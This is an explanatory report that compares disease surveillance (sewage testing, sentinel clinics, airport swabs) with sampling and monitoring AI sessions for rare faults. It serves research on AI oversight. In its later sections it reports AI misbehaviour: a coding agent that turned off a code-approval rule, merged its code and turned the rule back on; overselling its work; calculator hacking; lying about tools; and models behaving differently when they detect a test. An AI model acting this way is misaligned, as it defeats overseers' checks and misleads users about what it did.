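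Normalisation can't correct for people whose waste never enters the sewer. Wisconsin's programme tests sewage from 44 treatment plants that serve about half the state's population. Homes with septic tanks are mostly rural, so the programme underrepresents rural residents. The National Academies note that sewer systems tend to miss the areas with most of the intensive animal farming, although farm workers are among the people most likely to catch a new influenza virus from animals. The US national network also began mainly in cities, with its first sites in 64 urban counties and nine rural ones, according to Public Health Post's *Early Warning Signs from Wastewater Surveillance*.

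### Polio in Israel, London and New York

Sewage testing suits polio because most infections cause no paralysis. Perepliotchikov and colleagues cite a ratio of one paralysed patient to about 180 infections for type 1 poliovirus, and one to about 1,900 for type 2, among people with little or no vaccination. Injected vaccine protects people well against paralysis, but they can still catch the virus and shed it. In a well-vaccinated country, it can therefore take a very long time for a paralysed patient to appear.

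In April 2013, routine wastewater samples from Beersheba and Rahat in southern Israel contained wild type 1 poliovirus. *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* dates the national laboratory's confirmation to the end of May. A mass campaign with oral vaccine began on August 8. By September 1, according to *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign*, laboratories had found the virus in 87 of 220 samples collected since early February. Officials expanded sampling from less than half the population to about 80% and began sampling weekly instead of monthly.

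The poliovirus circulated in Israel for almost a year without paralysing anyone. In Syria and Iraq, where war had disrupted vaccination, the same strain caused 38 cases of paralytic polio. *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses* cites an assumption that surveillance for paralysis in Israel would have caught only about one infection in 7,000. Sewage testing found an outbreak that doctors would probably have missed, but the vaccination campaign began about four months after the first positive sample.

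*Sustained detection of type 2 poliovirus in London sewage* (Klapsa, Wilton and colleagues) reports 118 genetically linked poliovirus isolates in 21 of 52 samples collected between February and July 2022. The virus descended from a live vaccine strain and had lost two of the mutations that made it safe. The isolates were related and kept changing, which suggested that the virus was spreading from person to person rather than arriving many separate times. Officials added sampling sites, traced the spread to several boroughs in north and east London, and offered extra vaccine to children aged one to nine.

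Nobody found an infected person. In *Community surveillance after detection of poliovirus in the environment in London*, Rowland, Gopal and colleagues (2025) tested 1,251 leftover stool samples from 1,051 children who had seen a doctor for other reasons. None contained poliovirus. The children were better vaccinated than their neighbours, and the researchers suspect the survey missed the communities where the virus was spreading.

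Doctors identified paralytic polio in an unvaccinated adult from Rockland County, New York, in June 2022. Laboratories did not start testing sewage for polio until the next month, although stored samples existed from as early as March. They tested these along with new samples and found the virus at 12 of 51 treatment plants. *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023* reports no poliovirus in the five other participating states and cities, and concludes that the value of routine testing outside an outbreak is unclear.

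*Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* estimated that 1,401 unvaccinated people had been infected in the affected New York counties, or about 0.13% of the unvaccinated. At that infection rate in London, a random sample of 1,051 people would have had about a one-in-four chance of including no infected people. The London survey is therefore good evidence against a widespread outbreak but weak evidence against a small one.

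### How much warning sewage gives

The amount of warning depends on two delays:

Warning time = time from infection to a reported case − time from infection to a sewage result

Sewage testing can look better simply because doctors were slow. In early 2025, Houston researchers found measles virus in sewage collected on January 7, ten days before Texas confirmed its first case of the year. Rice University's *Rice researchers partnering with Houston Health Department on wastewater surveillance* describes the testing as retrospective. The ten days run from collecting the sample to confirming the case, so officials had less warning than that, if any.

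*Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak* found the virus in Oregon sewage from ten weeks before the first reported case in 2024. Nobody sequenced the early virus, so it may not have belonged to the same outbreak. Eight more cases appeared after the last positive sample, so a negative result does not show that an outbreak has ended. Colorado got a real warning in August 2025. Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues (2026) report in *Wastewater Surveillance for Measles Virus During a Measles Outbreak* that samples tested positive the week before officials learned of two patients.

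Evidence that wastewater gives early warning of COVID-19 cases is mixed. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* found that wastewater levels were most strongly associated with cases ten days later, but only for one of the two genes it measured. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* found the strongest association with cases on the same day, but it describes a warning window of up to 17 days because a weaker association lasted that long. That window is too generous, since epidemics rise and fall over weeks and today's wastewater level will be associated with next week's cases even if it gives no advance notice.

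*Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* found that, at a New York campus of 600 students, the virus appeared in sewage collected one day before the date of students' COVID-19 tests. The sample still had to reach a laboratory, so the researchers judged the lead too short to stop the first infected student from passing on the virus. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities* reports that results from care homes took about 26 to 37 hours for samples collected midweek. Friday samples took 74 hours because laboratory staff did not work at weekends.

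Even in the same city, wastewater's lead over case reports can change from one wave to the next. *A One-Year Wastewater-Based Surveillance Study of the Main Human Respiratory Viruses* describes a Spanish city where sewage showed the January 2021 surge before case reports did, while the July 2021 surge appeared in both at about the same time. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* explains some of the variation. The lead shrinks when people can get tested quickly, and it can become a lag as a wave declines, because people keep shedding virus after they recover. Early warning is most likely when clinical testing is poor or when many infections cause no symptoms, as with polio in Israel.

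### Testing for one virus or for all of them

A PCR test finds only the stretch of genetic material its designers chose, which can change when a virus mutates. In February 2026, two people with unrelated measles infections were isolating at home in different parts of Wisconsin. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's usual test detected the first infection, the only known case among about 30,000 people. The test came back positive hours before officials learned of the patient.

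The same test found nothing in eight samples from the sewer serving the second patient, who had a different strain with a mutation in the part of the genome the test looked for. Fewer than 2% of the known sequences of its type had the mutation when the designers built the test, but 75% of those collected after the test's release did. A different PCR test and untargeted sequencing both found the virus. The designers released a corrected version in March, but until then other programmes using the test could have missed the strain too.

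Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to choose a virus beforehand. But sewage is full of other material. If one fragment in 100 million came from the virus of interest, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to find about ten. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that works at this depth and has sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. An earlier paper, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, found untargeted sequencing too insensitive for tracking viral strains. It reported better results with a compromise that uses molecular bait to pull out material from many known viruses before sequencing. This method can detect a mutated relative of a known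 virus but not an entirely new one.

AI monitors face the same choice between testing for known faults and searching for unknown ones. A judge with instructions for 20 known faults works like a set of PCR tests. It gives consistent counts, but it can miss a fault that has changed form or nobody has listed. An open-ended search for anything odd is closer to untargeted sequencing, and it needs more reading and more human checking. A company can use the open-ended search to discover faults and then write a fixed test for each one, as laboratories design a PCR test after sequencing a new virus.

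### How many AI sessions to sample

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of sessions, and a judge recognises it with sensitivity s. Each session in a random sample then has a probability p × s of producing a correct flag. The chance that n sessions produce none is (1 − ps)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one correct flag, that has to be no more than 0.05:

(1 − ps)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values ln(1 − ps) is about −ps, so:

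n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

| How often the fault occurs | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches 50% | Judge catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 33,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 33 million | 60 million | 300 million |

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent and that the company draws them at random. If one customer's script produces most of the cases, they may all fall outside the sample. Reviewers also have to recognise the real case among the false alarms. With 600,000 sessions and a specificity of 99.9%, they would expect three correct flags and about 600 false ones.

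The same formula limits what a clean result can show. If a judge that catches half of all cases flags nothing in 700,000 sessions, the fault probably occurs in fewer than one session in about 117,000. In a service that handles ten million sessions a day, that still allows up to about 86 cases daily. If nobody knows the judge's sensitivity, a clean result sets no upper limit on how common the fault could be.

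For very rare faults, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance afterward. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten million sessions, and 90% of cases occur in the 1% of sessions where agents can change security settings. The fault is 90 times as common in that group, so the necessary sample falls from 30 million sessions to about 330,000, assuming a perfect judge. Health agencies do something similar when they test sewage from long-haul flights instead of a whole city. Both methods work only if the people choosing what to sample guess correctly where to look.

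### From Clio to Deployment Simulation

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an early system for studying samples of AI use. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, a model names each group, and analysts look at the groups instead of the conversations. Like untargeted sequencing, this can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But Clio protects privacy partly by discarding small groups, so a fault that appears in three conversations out of a million would probably not show up.

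Later systems, such as those used in *Who's in Charge?* and Sheahan's study of worsening moods, search for misbehaviour more directly. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts misbehaviour before a release by having a new model rewrite an older model's last replies.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the three models before it. They sampled messages uniformly, so a person who sent a thousand messages counted a thousand times as much as someone who sent one, much as a person who sheds more virus contributes more of it to a sewer.

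Before GPT-5.4 was released, OpenAI researchers registered forecasts of how often it would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They later corrected two errors, and both corrections made the method look less impressive. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across the models of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

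The simulation did well at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%). With so few cases, a method with a true accuracy of 64% could still get 12 right by chance. Three of the existing tests' six misses also came from prompts about extremism, which drew no bad replies from any model and so couldn't predict a change. When the researchers included misalignment, such as lying about tools, the simulation's accuracy on large changes was 84%.

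On the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance, the forecasts did no better than assuming nothing would change, mainly because they were worse for faults whose rates barely moved. A company could reasonably use the simulation to decide which faults to examine more closely before release, but should be wary of using its exact rates.

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. The previous model's real rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better guess. To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated setting. They calculated that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the largest error for any fault to a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the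 main problem was the simulation's software, which differed from the software that real users' messages passed through, and they have since replaced it.

### Finding a fault nobody has listed

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003%, or one message in 35,000. This threshold applies to their search of 700,000 real conversations after release, not to the simulation. They assumed they would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times in the search. A fault at the threshold would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

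The search found nothing new, as the researchers had predicted. The weak point is the assumption that the search never misses a fault that appears ten times. If it detected only half the examples of a subtle fault, the threshold for that fault would double to about 0.006%. The researchers have only one example supporting this assumption, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and they call it limited evidence because the fault was fairly common.

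OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate at which a behaviour can be measured. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain three or four cases, so a judge looking for a known fault might find some, while a search for new faults could easily miss them. Neither method could be expected to find a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations, which is why OpenAI keeps its deliberately difficult tests.

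### Whether models recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. They had a separate copy of the model read each session and classify it as a test or not. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested and for any discussion of how it was being overseen or graded.

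| | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The simulation came much closer to real use than the conventional tests did. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py" made many conventional tests recognizable. The 5% of real conversations that looked like tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

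This is good evidence that a simulation built from real messages removes the obvious clues. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, which is easier to make realistic than having a new model continue an old model's. Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down its suspicions, so a model that suspected a test without writing it down would score well on both.

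Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on real systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

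### Pooled sewage and separate transcripts

A sewage sample combines material from thousands of people in one test, while a judge has to read AI transcripts one at a time. In Wisconsin, one sample was enough to detect a single measles case among 30,000 people. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one session in 30,000, even a perfect judge would need to read about 90,000 sessions. Pooling keeps the price of sewage testing low but dilutes the signal from each person, whereas AI sampling avoids dilution but leaves most sessions unread. A company that can judge every session, as OpenAI does with its internal coding agents, doesn't need to sample.

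A flagged transcript is much easier to investigate than a positive sewage test. After a positive test, health officials know only that somebody upstream is infected, and they have to trace the source through smaller sewers or test people individually. London's officials did both and still found nobody. The National Academies recommend repeating a positive test for a rare pathogen and sequencing the virus before acting. A reviewer can read what the model did in a flagged transcript, check it against the logs and often identify the cause the same day. This makes random sampling more useful for investigating AI than sewage testing is for investigating disease.

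Reading individual transcripts is also more intrusive than testing a city's pooled sewage, and it raises questions of consent that pooled testing mostly avoids. Removing users' identities helps, but it can prevent a company from warning the person affected. Small pools cause similar problems in public health. Testing the waste from one aircraft can lead officials to its passengers, and is most useful when officials have already decided what to ask the passengers to do.

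A virus can't deliberately avoid the sewer, and random sampling gives a model no special cue to behave well, because the model doesn't have to be told that a particular session will be read later. But the judge still has to recognise deception in the sessions it reads. Williams and colleagues note that this often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. If future models' reasoning stops revealing intent, the judge could read as many sessions as before and miss most of the cases, as Wisconsin's test did with the mutated measles virus.

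### Traffic outside the sample

Just as wastewater sampling misses homes without sewers, samples of AI traffic can miss some users and products. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. It also excluded all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. Agents do much of their work in these excluded products, so the rates for chat are a poor guide to agents.

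Suppose a sample drawn from 60% of sessions shows five faults per 100,000, while the excluded 40% have 50 per 100,000. The true overall rate is 23 per 100,000 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50), more than four times the measured rate. A larger sample from the same 60% would not correct this error. Exclusions can also attract misuse. Few households would move to avoid wastewater sampling, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can switch to an excluded mode, such as a temporary chat, in seconds.

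If a business customer agreed, a developer could close one of these gaps by running judges inside the customer's own systems and collecting only the totals. The gap is harder to close for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer never receives the sessions. A health department knows roughly how many homes have septic tanks, and doctors can still report patients from those homes. Nobody has a comparable count of private AI sessions, so a developer can't calculate how much of its model's use it is missing.

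## Sentinel networks: watching chosen sites closely

A sentinel network gives up coverage to get better data from chosen sites. The sites use one case definition, record the same details about each patient and often stay in the network for years. This approach helps a health agency that can't afford to swab everyone with a cough, and an AI developer that can't sample some sessions because it never receives them.

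### How a flu network works

England's main network of family doctors has collected data since the 1960s. In 1977 it had 39 practices with about 200,000 patients. By 2021 it had 1,879 practices with 17 million patients, or 31% of the population, according to *Enabling genomic surveillance from 30 years of linked English sentinel network data* (de Lusignan et al., 2025). Practices volunteer, and the organisers try to keep the mix representative. *The Impact of Point-of-Care Testing for Influenza on Antimicrobial Stewardship (PIAMS)* reports that the network's patients broadly match the country in age, ethnicity, region and deprivation.

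Most of these practices share only coded medical records. Just over 150 also take swabs, on terms set out in *Commissioning Letter* (de Lusignan, 2025). A doctor or patient has to take the swab within seven days of the first symptoms, when a test is most likely to find a virus. The laboratory won't test a sample unless the form gives the patient's details, the date symptoms began and the date of the swab. Practices are paid £12.50 for each valid sample. They also receive the test results, usually within ten days, and a dashboard of their own figures.

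Patients in England register with a practice, so the number of people covered by the network's counts is known. In late March 2026, the UK Health Security Agency's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) gave a rate of 3.8 consultations for flu-like illness per 100,000 registered patients. The swabs show how much of that illness is flu. For Switzerland, where 160 to 180 doctors take part, *Insights into respiratory illness at the population level* multiplies the consultation rate by the share of swabs that test positive. If 40 people per 100,000 consulted a doctor for flu-like illness and half the swabs contained flu, about 20 per 100,000 consulted a doctor because of flu.

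That estimate leaves out people who stay at home, and it depends on doctors swabbing a fair selection of patients. *Trends in human parainfluenza virus in Scotland* describes the patients swabbed there as a convenience sample of those whom doctors have time to recruit.

The choice of site can strongly affect what a sentinel network detects. Botnen, Knudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Primary care sentinel surveillance of influenza-like illness*, describe a Danish network of 156 of the country's roughly 1,700 practices, which sent in 4,391 swabs in the 2021–22 season. About half contained a virus, but only 7% contained the COVID-19 virus, although other Danish systems showed far more infection. They suggest that people with COVID-19 were testing themselves at home, and that doctors had discouraged people with respiratory symptoms from visiting. The next season, the network, which had recently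 switched from winter-only to year-round sampling, detected an unusually early wave of RSV.

A sentinel site can also detect something nobody was looking for. In 2023, a routine swab taken in the part of England with the most pigs contained a strain of influenza from pigs. In response, officials increased swabbing nearby.

### Chickens as sentinels for West Nile virus

West Nile virus circulates among birds, and mosquitoes pass it to people. *Experimental infection of chickens as candidate sentinels for West Nile virus* (2001) explains that captive animals show more precisely than other methods where and when mosquitoes are spreading a virus, which makes chickens good sentinels. The ideal sentinel bird catches the virus easily but doesn't fall ill.

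In Los Angeles, researchers kept ten hens at each of six sites. *Antecedent Avian Immunity Limits Tangential Transmission of West Nile Virus to Humans* describes how they took a few drops of blood from each hen every two weeks and tested the blood for antibodies. If a hen tested positive for the first time, a mosquito had probably infected it at that site within the past few weeks. A hen that already has antibodies can't reveal a new infection, so the researchers replaced birds once at least five in a flock had antibodies.

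Between 2015 and 2020, laboratories across California tested 58,648 blood samples from chickens in 34 counties and found West Nile antibodies in 1,542 chickens from 26 counties. The same flocks were less dependable for detecting a related virus that causes St. Louis encephalitis. *Epidemiologic and environmental characterization of the Re-emergence of St. Louis Encephalitis Virus* reports that in some counties and years the chickens tested positive while trapped mosquitoes did not, and in others the reverse. Either method alone would have missed some of the virus's spread.

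*Methodology and results of integrated WNV surveillance programmes in Serbia* reports that West Nile virus has appeared in US chicken flocks several weeks before human cases. In Los Angeles, infections in chickens matched the timing of human illness, which makes them a sound measure of risk but doesn't show that they give advance warning.

An AI company could create an equivalent of sentinel chickens by setting up accounts that send the same tasks through its product every day, as an ordinary customer would. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the results would suggest that the model or its tools had changed. However, the tasks are tests rather than real use, so they would reveal only the faults they can trigger.

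### Testing arriving travellers

A new variant of the COVID-19 virus often reaches a country by air, so a health agency can look for it at airports. In the US programme, volunteers arriving on international flights each give two nasal swabs. *Notes from the Field* describes how a laboratory pools one swab from each of up to ten travellers and sequences the pool if it tests positive. Staff then test the second swabs individually to find who was infected. On August 10, 2023, ten travellers at Dulles airport, near Washington, gave swabs for one pool. Sequencing identified the new variant BA.2.86 a week later, and by August 20 staff had traced it to a US resident returning from Japan.

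In its first five months, the programme enrolled 28,656 travellers at four airports, and *The Impact of Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance on SARS-CoV-2 Variant Detection* reports that 19% of the pools tested positive. Patel, Cumming and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation Study of Surveillance Strategies for Faster Detection of Novel SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, note that the programme found one variant seven days earlier than anywhere else in the United States and a second variant 43 days earlier.

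Patel and colleagues also simulated a variant that began abroad and spread to England. They measured the time from the world's first case to the first sample taken from an infected person in England.

| Who is tested | Median days to detection |
|---|---|
| 10% of arrivals from the affected country | 131 |
| 50% of arrivals from the affected country | 114 |
| Half of the infected people who go to hospital | 142–150 |
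| A community survey of about 140,000 tests every two weeks | 157 |

The simulation assumed 250 arrivals a day from the affected country. Testing 10% of them, or 25 a day, found the variant 26 days sooner than a survey that ran about 10,000 tests a day. The comparison favours airport testing, because a real agency wouldn't know in advance which country to watch and would have to test travellers from many. The figures also leave out sequencing time, which was a week at Dulles.

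### Representative sites and high-risk sites

Airports are good places to find a new variant because infected people from abroad pass through them early. For the same reason, the share of travellers who are infected is a poor estimate of the share of residents who are. US health officials therefore use the traveller programme to look for new variants and a national sequencing programme, described in *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*, to estimate how common each variant is.

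The chance of early detection depends on the share of cases that pass through the chosen sites. Call that share f, and let s be the chance that a site recognises a case it sees. By the same reasoning as for random samples, the chance of recognising at least one of the first k cases is:

1 − (1 − f × s)ᵏ

On average, the network recognises its first case after 1/(f × s) cases have occurred. The table assumes that sites recognise half the cases they see.

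| Share of cases passing through the sites | Chance of detection within 10 cases | Within 100 cases | Average cases until first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 200 |
| 10% | 40% | 99% | 20 |
| 30% | 80% | almost 100% | about 7 |

Sentinel sites' share of cases can differ greatly from their share of people. Suppose a group of high-risk sites handles 1% of AI sessions but has 20% of the cases of some fault. Monitoring those sites would detect the fault as early as a representative network covering 20% of all sessions. But the fault rate at those sites would be 20 times the overall rate, and correcting for this would require knowing how concentrated the fault was, which nobody would know for a new fault.

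How much time wider coverage saves depends on whether cases are growing or steady. If an outbreak doubles every week, doubling the share of cases covered brings detection forward by about a week. Going from 10% to 50% should save about 16 days (7 × log₂ 5), close to the 17 in Patel and colleagues' simulation. An AI fault doesn't spread from user to user, so it may occur at a steady rate from the day of release. At one case a day, sites that cover 1% of cases and recognise half of those would take an average of 200 days to detect the fault. Sites that cover 10% would take 20 days, so choosing better sites can save months when a fault is rare and steady.

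### Possible sentinels for AI

Organisations that use agents could donate their logs, which would cover work that a developer's own samples often exclude, such as sessions inside business products or with downloadable models. The organisations could also explain what each task was and whether the result proved correct. But organisations that volunteer may be more careful than average, and they may withhold their most sensitive work.

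*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection, open to any researcher, of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. Developers join by installing a tool that records their prompts, the agent's replies and actions, and which lines of code the developer and the agent each wrote. The researchers remove names and passwords before release. These developers are early adopters working in public, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code.

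The collection may also miss sessions that users abandoned. A judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the collection, and each scored zero, the true average would be about 66.

A few contributors can dominate such a collection. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) started from an earlier version and filtered it to 716 sessions. A random sample of 100 of these would have contained about 31 from a single project, the logging tool itself. The researchers instead took one session from each project in turn, up to four per project, which gave them 100 sessions from 41 projects. This adds variety, but a rate calculated from the balanced sample no longer describes the average session.

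A developer's own staff are the nearest equivalent of arriving travellers, because they often use a new model before anyone else. OpenAI found its long-running model's split-credential trick during limited internal use, before a wider release. But staff are a poor guide to how common a fault will be among customers, because they are unusually skilled, some provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and their employer decides what to publish.

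### One set of judges, two very different results

In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of about 8,600 coding sessions. Roughly 5,000 came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The study measured overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without the user's permission. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required somebody to approve its code, merged the code, and switched the rule back on.

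To build each judge, the team gave Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour and some annotated examples. Claude Fable drafted detailed criteria, which the team edited by hand. They tried the criteria on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that the behaviour was absent from each severe case and decide whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the criteria again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

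A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. These checks were mainly designed to remove false alarms among severe cases, so they provide little evidence of how many severe cases the judge missed. Transluce also marked a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, which probably makes the severe rates too low.

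| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

At SWE-chat's rate, Transluce's 3,671 sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion, but they contained one at most. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the judge and its criteria were the same, so the difference must come from the sites' users, tasks, rules and choice of models. An organisation that watched only one site would conclude that severe evasion occurs in about one session in 50 if it chose SWE-chat, or hardly ever if it chose Transluce's sessions.

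One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half of the total. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained explicit rules for reviewing code, which gave the agent something to evade. A site with no review rules would have a rate of zero even if its agents were prone to evasion. The exposure for monitor evasion should therefore be the number of sessions that had a check to evade.

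The same problem undermines comparisons between models. In SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 62% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. The samples are small, and people may have given the two models quite different work. Transluce warns that a reliable comparison would require running every model on the same tasks.

### Can public conversations replace private ones?

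OpenAI tested whether outsiders could forecast a model's faults without private data by using WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, the same method as in Deployment Simulation. A judge then looked for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in private ChatGPT traffic.

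The public conversations worked better than their age would suggest. Williams and colleagues report that, for three of the models, estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with public conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate on WildChat conversations, so old conversations can reveal a fault that didn't exist when people wrote them.

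WildChat was weaker at ranking models. In 64% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside researcher could use it to learn which faults are common, but shouldn't use it alone to choose between two similar models.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts, the error roughly tripled.

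The forecasts were much worse for the six categories of fault connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Errors for these categories averaged about 37 times those for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The cause was the sample, in which about two-thirds of conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even the private data came from ChatGPT, so the test provides little evidence about dedicated coding products.

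Researchers outside OpenAI know how far to trust WildChat only because OpenAI compared it with private traffic. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so the dataset may work less well for other companies' models. Nobody has published a similar check of SWE-chat against a developer's private coding traffic. That check would be more useful now, because agents can do more damage than chatbots.

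### What an AI sentinel agreement could specify

The proposal below is inferred from the health networks and AI studies above and does not describe an existing programme. SWE-chat comes closest, but its contributors are self-selected and have no obligation to stay. The CDC's traveller testing is a precedent for using commercial hosts. *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025) describes how the CDC set it up with a biotech company and a chain of airport spas.

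The network would need a representative group of organisations, chosen at random within each industry and size band, and a separate high-risk group, such as companies whose agents can change security settings or move money. It should publish the two groups' results separately. It should also favour more sites over more sessions per site, because sessions at one site tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

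Effective sample = total sessions / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of sessions per site and ρ measures how alike sessions within a site are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.05, 20 sites with 1,000 sessions each provide about as much information as 390 independent sessions. The same 20,000 sessions spread across 200 sites would provide about as much as 3,400.

Each record should include the model version, the standing instructions, the tools and permissions the agent had, the full log of its actions, its final report and, where available, its reasoning. It should also state which checks or review rules applied, since Transluce's results depended heavily on them. Sites would also have to report their total number of sessions, or nobody could calculate a rate. As with the English swabs, the network should reject incomplete records and tell the site why. Software should fill in nearly all the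 fields, because Danish doctors who left their network mainly blamed the time participation took.

Transcripts should be kept long enough for a new judge to reread old sessions. England's reference laboratory freezes what is left of each swab, and researchers later sequenced RSV from samples dating back to 2008. A reasonable starting point would be to keep full transcripts for a year and to keep only the labels and short redacted extracts permanently.

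Access is harder to arrange than in medicine. The English network collects only coded entries, not doctors' free-text notes, but an AI transcript is almost entirely free text. As already suggested for business customers, the judges could run inside each organisation's own systems and send out only labels and counts. A few named reviewers, independent of both the organisation and the model's developer, would read flagged sessions there, plus a random sample of unflagged ones to check for missed cases. The agreement should let them request extra sessions after a serious finding, as English officials increased swabbing around the swine flu case. An agent's instructions should not reveal that its site belongs to the network, in case the model behaves differently when observed.

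Sites should commit to at least two years and give several months' notice before leaving. Suppose a network has ten equal sites, nine with a severe-case rate of 0.1% and one with 1.9%, for an overall rate of 0.28%. If the high-rate site leaves, the overall rate falls to 0.1%, and a reader might credit a new model with an improvement that never happened. The network should calculate trends only from sites that were present throughout the period. This is practical if few sites leave, and in Denmark 143 of the 156 practices stayed for the following season.

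## Reports from the public and the press

Event-based surveillance, which relies on news stories, rumours and posts by the public, can cover places that have no sentinel site. Health agencies often first hear of an outbreak this way. Most outsiders who study AI misbehaviour also depend on such reports, because they can't see developers' logs.

### From a rumour to an alert

Two of the oldest systems are ProMED, an email service that scientists started in 1994, and the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the Canadian government developed with the World Health Organization (WHO) a few years later. ProMED relies on its readers and expert editors, while GPHIN leaves more of the early work to software. Both follow the same four steps:

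1. Collection. ProMED's readers and staff send in news stories, official notices and first-hand accounts. GPHIN's software searches news databases in several languages around the clock.
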